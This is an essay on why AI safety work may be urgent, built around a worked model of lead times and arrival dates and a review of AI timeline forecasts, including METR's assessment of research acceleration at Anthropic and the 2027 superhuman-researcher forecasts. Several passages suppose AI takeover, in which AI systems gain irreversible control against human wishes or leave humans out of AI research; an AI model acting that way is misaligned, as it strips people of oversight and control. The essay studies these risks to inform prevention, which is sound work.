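# Arguments for urgent AI safety work and the timelines they assume

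## How an argument for urgent safety work is built

An urgency argument is an argument that people should do AI safety work now, or faster than they currently do, because of when advanced AI may arrive. Safety work is the research, policy and institution-building meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The technical part includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside those systems) and testing. The political part includes licensing rules, outside audits and treaties.

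Writers have argued for urgent safety work under very different forecasts, so the argument cannot rest on the forecast date alone. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work should come first, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, in a forecast for the nonprofit AI Futures Project titled *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

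An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Careful forecasters spread their probabilities over a range of years. One common milestone is transformative AI, which could change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Another is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months and a slow one takes many years, though usage varies. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, cites one definition of a slow takeoff, in which GDP doubles over the four years before it first doubles in a single year. He finds this arbitrary and would rather have an estimate of the time between two named milestones. The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, it would take 1.5 years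 to go from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The economist Li Gan adopts this estimate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

Lead time is the time between starting a piece of safety work and when it can protect anyone. The catastrophe in most urgency arguments is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. Gan models it as an irreversible loss of human control.

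### The five premises

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, put nearly the whole argument into one short paper by 25 researchers, which *Science* published in May 2024. Spelled out in full, an argument of this kind has five premises:

1. Advanced AI may arrive soon.
2. The safety work takes long.
3. No clear warning will come early enough to start the work then.
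4. Without the work, the outcome is likely to be catastrophic.
5. Starting now costs less than it saves.

The premise about arrival is only that highly capable AI may come soon, so a reader can accept it without believing that such AI will arrive in 2027. Bengio and colleagues ask readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans across many critical domains "within the current decade or the next". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly treats a broad range of dates as plausible, including early ones, because technology is hard to forecast and existing forecasts vary widely.

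An argument for urgency needs a premise about how long safety work takes, because even if advanced AI is near, there is no hurry if the work is quick. Joe Carlsmith states this premise in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: "Safety progress takes time." *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) replies to people who think superintelligence is centuries away that safety mechanisms may take even longer to develop. Urgency therefore depends on the gap between the time left and the time the work needs, both of which are unknown, and someone with a distant forecast can have as much reason to hurry as someone with a near one. Ord suggests that adding staff at the end might not close the gap, because some research has serial depth: each stage has to be in place before the next can begin, like the storeys of a skyscraper. He felt less certain about this than about the other factors he discussed.

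Even slow work could wait if a warning were sure to come in time. Work with a five-year lead time would need a warning five years ahead. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a later essay, Ord thinks this very unlikely. He expects the dates to remain uncertain until events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will be possible.

Bengio and colleagues warn that humans may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that this could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Some writers go further and treat doom as the only alternative to safety work. An argument for urgency doesn't require that claim, because it depends on how much the work lowers the chance of catastrophe. Work that lowers the chance from 90% to 80% reduces it by as many percentage points as work that lowers it from 20% to 10%. Even a very high danger would be no reason to start early if no work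 could reduce it.

Bengio and colleagues say that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". But Ord thought in 2014 that specific research done then might well have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, because it could so easily address the wrong risk.

### The decisive window

An invented example shows how the premises combine. A piece of safety work takes five years, and its planners can start now or in five years. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the work is ready when advanced AI arrives and 20% if it is not.

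| When advanced AI arrives | Chance of this | Risk if work starts now | Risk if work starts in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| In years 5 to 10 | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Later | 55% | 10% | 10% |

Weighting each row by its chance gives an overall risk of 12% for the immediate start and 14.5% for the late one. The gain from starting now is 2.5 percentage points, and all of it comes from the middle row: 0.25 × 0.10. If AI comes within five years, the work is too late under either plan. If it comes after year ten, both plans are early enough. The years between make up the decisive window, the span of arrival dates for which work started now is ready in time and work started later is not. With a lead time of *L* years, a postponement of *d* years and an arrival date *T*, the rule is:

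gain from starting now = P(*L* < *T* ≤ *L* + *d*) × (risk without the work − risk with it)

Now suppose that alarming news shifts the chances to 60%, 25% and 15%. The risk rises to 16% if work starts now and 18.5% if it starts later. The gain from starting now is still 2.5 points, because probability has moved from after the window to before it, leaving the 25% chance inside the window unchanged. There is now a 60% chance that the work will be too late under either plan.

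Shorter timelines raise the value of starting now when they move probability into the window, and lower it when they move probability from the window into the years before it. With chances of 20% before the window, 55% during it and 25% after it, the gain would be 5.5 points. With chances of 80%, 15% and 5%, it would be only 1.5 points.

The shorter forecast does make extra time more valuable. If governments or companies could delay every arrival date by five years while the safety work continued, work started now would be ready in every case. That delay would remove 2 points of risk under the original forecast and 6 under the shorter one.

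Real forecasts differ by about as much as these two invented ones. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and that Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. For work that takes two years to produce results, those figures are roughly the chance that it comes too late even if it starts today. By Patel's account, both agreed that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

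Whether to start five-year work now is a separate question from whether it is worth doing at all. Ord addresses the second question in his essay for Forethought. A book needs about five years to have real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so a book project keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. In the invented example, starting the work today instead of never doing it reduces risk by 8 points under the original forecast and by 4 under the shorter one. Shorter timelines make the long project less valuable, but they don't change the case against postponing it.

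These results depend on using the whole spread of possible dates. *Timelines to what?*, a forum post by tlevin (2026), compares starting a policy career in January 2027 with first taking a two-year master's degree that makes the person 40% more effective. Treating the median forecast, the end of 2033, as a deadline makes the two options exactly equal, because seven years of work matches five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. The degree comes out slightly ahead when the probability is spread over several four-year periods.

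The fixed lead time is also a simplification. *You should delay engineering heavy research* points out that later projects can overtake earlier ones when technology improves fast enough. It gives the example of a space probe launched in 2040, which would probably reach Alpha Centauri before one launched in 2025. Suppose better AI tools cut the five-year project to two years for anyone who starts it in year five, so that the late start is ready in year seven. If arrival is equally likely in each year from five to ten, the gain from starting now falls from 2.5 points to 1.

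### If unfinished work gives some protection

The calculation so far has assumed that unfinished work gives no protection. Suppose instead that protection grows in proportion to the years of work done, so that two and a half years of work deliver half the cut in risk, and that AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment within each five-year period. If AI arrives in the first five years, the immediate start has on average achieved half its protection and the late start none. If it arrives in the next five, the immediate start has achieved all its protection and the late start on average half. In both periods, the immediate start cuts risk by an average of 5 percentage points more than the late start, so the expected gain is 5 points multiplied by the chance of arrival within ten years. The gain is 2.25 points under the original forecast and 4.25 under the shorter one, so on these assumptions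 shorter timelines nearly double the value of starting now.

Diminishing returns strengthen the effect. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, expects that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of success will rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each extra unit of work adds less than the one before. If protection in the example follows such a curve (proportional to log(1 + *y*) after *y* years, and complete at year five), the gains become about 2.2 and 4.7 points. Cotton-Barratt adds that only people working today can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will have the chance to prepare for a late one, a difference the all-or-nothing version leaves out.

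Which version is more accurate depends on the work. A treaty that one major power has not yet signed may protect nobody, while a better test for dangerous behaviour can help with the next model. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that gradually lowers the danger as it grows. In his numerical scenario, the most advanced model, without protection, is about 57 times as hazardous as a proposed ceiling allows, so research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. That takes at least 17.2 months, even if a lab devotes all its computing power to safety. A lab that had to stop halfway would miss the ceiling but would still have cut the hazard more than sevenfold. However, the scenario draws on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

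Safety researchers also disagree about whether there is time for gradual improvement. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". It contrasts his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who still fears that there is too little time to iterate. If Yudkowsky is right, the all-or-nothing calculations are the better guide. Developers can also choose work that allows for this possibility. The Google DeepMind paper calls for an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if timelines prove short.

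### Start early, work faster or slow AI down

The premises support three practical conclusions, which are to start safety work earlier, finish it faster or delay advanced AI. Starting early is the natural advice when advanced AI seems decades away, and *AI Risk Skepticism* gives this advice in reply to those who see no hurry.

Some proposals aim to shorten the lead time by speeding up safety work. Bengio and colleagues ask technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Carlsmith puts much of his hope in automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the safety work, because he considers human researchers "too scarce and slow".

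Calls to slow AI down have grown louder as forecast timelines have shortened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he wants companies to hold back capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. The AI Futures Project would go much further and delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027.

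The table below shows how many percentage points of risk each of the three removes in the invented example. In the rows for faster work and for delay, the work starts now and continues throughout.

| Change | Original forecast, all-or-nothing | Shorter forecast, all-or-nothing | Original forecast, partial protection | Shorter forecast, partial protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now instead of in five years | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 4.25 |
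| Halve the lead time | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Delay AI by five years | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

A shorter forecast triples the value of delay in both versions. Under that forecast, delay is worth more than an early start if unfinished work is worth nothing (6 points against 2.5), but less if protection builds up steadily (3 against 4.25). The table leaves out costs, and holding back a global industry for five years would cost far more than funding a research programme.

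People who want to slow AI down also disagree about how much time the work needs. According to Gan, Amodei thinks slower progress could add a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. Suppose the work needs ten years and AI would otherwise arrive in one. A two-year delay then adds no protection on the all-or-nothing view, but adds a fifth of full protection if protection grows in proportion to the work done. Carlsmith's belief that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference is much easier to defend if unfinished work also protects people.

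## How writers state when advanced AI will arrive

The value of starting safety work early depends on how likely advanced AI is to arrive in the period when an early start would make a difference. Published forecasts seldom give that probability. Most give a milestone and a year, so forecasters can seem to disagree when they agree about the future, or the reverse.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), compares two forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the range of human abilities. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended his annual *State of AI Report* with the prediction "AGI 2027", but did not define AGI. Four months earlier LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events), had given 2050 as its median date. LEAP's definition is demanding,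 as it requires AI to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

This 23-year gap probably comes partly from a disagreement about progress and partly from the definitions. Nobody can tell how much comes from each, because Benaich hasn't stated what would count as AGI. Lee asks how anyone will grade the prediction a year from now. Benaich grades himself every autumn, and he counted two of his previous ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He judges a prediction with several conditions against all of them, but "AGI 2027" has none.

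### Time until what?

In his November 2026 post, Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines:

- an AI system gains some particular set of capabilities
- AI has some stated impact on the physical world
- the world passes a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice
- AI takes over AI research and development, leaving humans functionally out of the loop
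- AI is visibly in charge
- every human being is dead

These events could fall close together or years apart. AI research happens largely on computers, so AI could take it over while hospitals and building sites look much as they did before. A gap of this kind already exists. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics but had not had large effects on GDP or employment. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, so a point of no return could also come before anyone sees AI in charge.

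He thinks AI able to take over AI research is less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027, though not far below that. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He considers a point of no return in 2027 possible but unlikely. Two accurate reports of his timeline could therefore differ, one giving nearly even odds for 2027 and the other a later date, because they describe different events.

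The choice of event matters for urgency because different kinds of safety work have different deadlines. Methods for checking research done by AI have to be ready before companies hand their research over to it. A treaty has to take effect before the point of no return. Support for people who lose their jobs can come later, when AI starts to affect the economy. Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2029 and has large economic effects in 2034. A five-year project that starts in 2027 would finish in 2032, three years too late for the first event but two years before the second.

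In his essay for Forethought, Ord chooses transformative AI as his milestone because people usually want their plans to pay off before it arrives. His examples are a doubling of technological progress, AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. The last two could be years apart, since an AI might be capable of a takeover long before employers have reorganised half the world's jobs around it. A forecast of mass unemployment could therefore give a misleadingly late deadline for preventing a takeover.

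Writers also disagree about whether to keep the vaguer terms. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks "AGI" tends to confuse more than it clarifies, because experts use it so differently. In her 2025 essay *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, she prefers "human-level AI", which is obviously vague and so prompts readers to ask "human-level at what?"

Ord is more forgiving of the term "AGI", despite its vagueness. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers below can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud, even though they won't be able to name the moment they enter it. He concedes that the term becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and he thinks this is already starting to happen. In February 2026, *Nature* published an argument that current AI should count as AGI. By that definition, AGI had already arrived when LEAP gave its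 median forecast of 2050 four months later.

### "Short" and "long" timelines

Many discussions name neither a milestone nor a year and simply describe people as having short or long timelines. The meaning of these labels has changed. Toner recalls that, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people with "short" timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. That was a bold claim at the time, and one 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend a probability of just over 10% for such AI by 2036.

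The people who made the claim concluded that work should begin immediately on safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies, because these might take years or decades. Their opponents, with "long" timelines, saw no evidence that AI would become very advanced in, say, the next 30 years. They wanted to concentrate on the problems of existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner considers this a perfectly sensible debate, whoever was right.

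Since then, writers have kept the same labels for timelines but attached earlier dates to them. According to Ord's summary of Toner's essay, many of the firmest believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Ord's own example of a long timeline is Ege Erdil's median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. His example of a very short one is Dario Amodei's prediction in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. A survey of thousands of AI researchers found that their timelines shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

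A long timeline today is therefore about as long as the one people once gave as a reason to start immediately. Someone who now says there is no hurry because advanced AI is 20 years away needs a further reason, perhaps that the work takes less time than people used to think or that it will go better later.

A writer can doubt a particular early date and still see a need for more preparation. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* precisely defines a prediction by Anthropic and gives it around a 6% chance of coming true. It still considers powerful AI more likely than not within ten years, and warns that society is "massively underpreparing" for the risks.

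### Why one year cannot summarise a forecast

A forecaster who names a single year leaves out most of the information in the forecast, even when the milestone is precise. Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, meaning he sees a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He also gives a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years. Counting from early 2026, when he published the essay, these figures imply roughly the following spread.

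| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2029 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 2029 to 2031 | 10% | 5% |
| 2031 to 2038 | 30% | 4.3% |
| 2038 to 2126 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

In Ord's forecast, the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives is highest around 2030, but half of the total probability falls after 2038 because small yearly chances add up over many decades. Ord can therefore say both that AI could transform the world within five years (a 20% chance) and that it will more likely take longer (80%). Forethought's essay attributes much of the public disagreement to people describing different parts of such a distribution. Those who worry about catastrophe talk about the early years because an early arrival would matter so much. More conservative voices say that 10 to 20 years is more likely than just a few, and Ord accepts both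 points.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a narrower curve, which Ord reproduces, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In early 2026, he considered 2028 the most likely single year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so both "most likely in 2028" and "probably not by 2028" were accurate reports of his view. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

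Ord divides this curve by US presidential term, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. The next term has the highest probability mainly because less than three years of the current term remained. The chance per year was about 10% in the current term and 9% in the next. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have ignored 65% of the probability.

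These spreads make it possible to estimate how urgent a project is, which the medians of 2030 and 2038 alone do not. For example, a project might be ready in early 2029, or four years later if its planners postpone it. The chance that AI arrives between those dates is 35% on Kokotajlo's curve and about 19% on Ord's, assuming Ord's probability is spread evenly within each row of the table. If the project would reduce risk by the same amount in both cases, postponing it loses nearly twice as much expected risk reduction on Kokotajlo's curve as on Ord's. The comparison is rough because the two men forecast somewhat different milestones.

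Ord imagines a policymaker who hears Kokotajlo explain the curve and concludes that he has "no idea when it will happen", since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this is a better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would understand as three to five. But a policymaker might treat "no idea" as permission to wait, and would be less likely to do so after hearing that there is a 28% chance it will happen before the next president takes office.

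Naming one year also makes it hard to tell when forecasters have changed their minds. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, for reporting 2027 as a confident prediction. Others compared the most likely year in an old forecast with the median of a new one. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, that comparison would show a delay from 2028 to 2030 even if his forecast had not changed. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole field if 2027 passes without advanced AI, because so many of them took the scenario as a prediction of that exact year.

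Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their forecasts in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked their median dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The medians moved later during 2025, then those of Kokotajlo and co-author Eli Lifland moved earlier in the first months of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the earlier shift to AI agents improving at programming faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier still, and by November Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance that AI will outdo top experts before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

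### How earlier forecasts turned out

One way to choose between forecasters is to compare their past accuracy. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored several groups, himself included, against 18 months of AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who overestimated it, and only slightly. A reader who assumed that what they promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

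Todd's comparisons include these:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
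| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than those of most experts and superforecasters, so the typical forecast was further off than the table shows.

The worst forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters also predicted that advanced AI would arrive around 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts.

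In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. That forecast was wrong by decades, as OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted a solution this early, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

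*AI 2027*, which many readers took for an extreme scenario, has been more accurate than most forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which spans 2027 in the scenario, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

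This record is a good reason to distrust late dates from groups that have repeatedly been surprised, but it is weaker evidence for any particular early date. The misses share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so everyone who had expected a slowdown was wrong on many measures at once.

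Test scores may also be a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But a person can expect rapid gains on tests and still have long timelines if they doubt that the tests measure progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. For someone with Erdil's view, a near-perfect score on FrontierMath would be little reason to shorten their timeline. The economic record gives that view some support, since AI has not yet had large effects on GDP and employment, as most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted.

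### Where forecasters stood in November 2026

By late 2026, several prominent forecasts for advanced AI had moved to within about three years. Croxton (2026) writes in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligence may arrive as early as 2027. That date is the early end of a range, so someone whose median estimate is much later could still agree with the statement.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has a demanding definition of AGI, which is a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. His proposed test, which Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* calls the Einstein Test, is whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, then gave three to five years in June and two to three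 in October.

In calendar terms, Hassabis's earlier estimate ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and his later one ran from late 2028 to late 2029. The start of the range moved about eight months earlier, and the end moved about 20 months earlier.

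## The forecasts for 2027 and what they assume

The shortest serious forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote on 10 November 2026 that AI would probably outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027. Its main evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

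### What METR found at Anthropic

A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the investigation, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team studied staffing data, employee surveys, training compute (the computing power used to train a model) and test results for released and unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The main published yardstick is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic made as much progress on such tests in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

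METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It was much less sure of the 80% figure and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

The doubling is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's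 Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

Most of these tests consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. Outsiders can't check the whole case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

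Even so, METR thought that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted by Chan and Huamani). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How the forecasters got from a doubling to 2027

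The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. The scenario has two endings, one where the companies race on and one where they slow down. When the authors published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use two milestones in their forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, gave even odds of an SAR before 2029.

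Three months later Lifland and colleagues revised those forecasts sharply. They first worked out how much of the doubling AI had caused, and got a speed-up of 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.74 (2^0.8). The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top.

A speed-up of 1.7 was far above what their model had predicted. Even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of one that large by November 2026. The 1.7 figure also put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the team's earlier comparison had found progress running at only 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. The earlier comparison averaged many quantities, while the new one covers only how much AI speeds up AI research.

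The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive:

| Method | What it assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks as it has recently | Late 2027 |
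| Speed-up per point of capability | Each extra point on the Epoch index speeds research up by a growing factor | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better AI software speeds up further software progress in a feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |

Where the table gives two dates, which one applies depends on a further assumption. For instance, under the speed-up-per-point method, an SAR arrives in December 2027 if staff reports are accurate, and in July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, so that the whole speed-up has happened since.

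The clustering of dates in 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from one company and several use the same METR estimate. If that estimate is too high, all the methods that use it will be wrong. The earliest date is also the most sensitive to its assumptions. When the forecasters add the condition that AI's speed-up was 1.2 in May, the model's date moves later, because in most of the simulated futures that reach 1.7, the speed-up grows faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

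The research-taste, labour and automation methods may err in the other direction, because they leave out any further acceleration from AI doing more of the research. However, the forecasters concede that staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

The authors each thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. TED-AI would arrive that soon only if AI is really causing a large speed-up, progress stays fast, automated AI research quickly leads to AI that excels at everything else, and nobody deliberately slows down.

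### Whether AI is causing the speed-up

A company has to make its researchers far more than twice as productive to double its overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimates the necessary increase in three steps.

- **Software has to make up for training compute.** Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute used to supply between a third and a half of the progress and still grows at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
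- **Researchers need computers to test their ideas.** If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in software, which is 4 to 9 times.
- **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the labour speed-up has to be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of gain "serial labor acceleration". The gain is fourfold if a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having staff who could do four hours' work in every hour without it. Anthropic's employees have reported gains on this scale in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji. The reported speed-up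 reached twelvefold in October.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings and then changed his mind. On 22 November, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) asked what such a speed-up would imply about a company's choices. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which a sevenfold labour speed-up is enough for AI to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. In that case, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best models. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree.

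The 98% follows from a rule that making people faster is worth more than hiring more of them, because people who work side by side duplicate effort and wait for one another. Tadepalli's figures fit a square-root version of the rule, in which staff who work seven times as fast achieve as much as 49 times as many people at normal speed. One researcher in 49, or about 2% of the staff, could then do as much with the AI as the whole staff could without it.

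OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. If 60% of the team can do the whole team's work, the square-root rule gives a speed-up of about 1.3, and the answer about compute gives nearly the same result. A labour speed-up of that size would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks the true gain was only a little higher.

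He has a plausible explanation for the large numbers in the Slack polls. With AI he wrote his review of the METR report in eight hours, and without it he would probably have needed a working week. He might therefore have reported a fivefold gain, although it applied only to that review and not to his work as a whole. People may also give higher answers when a poll asks for multiples, since someone who says "12x" might hesitate to claim to be 1,100% more productive.

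OpenAI's survey is an imperfect test because it comes from a different company and compares new models with GPT-5.2 instead of with no AI. The 1.3 figure therefore excludes any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself. But if the two companies are alike, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to make researchers more than five times as fast for the total to reach seven. The survey is good reason to doubt the tenfold figure, though it can't establish the true one.

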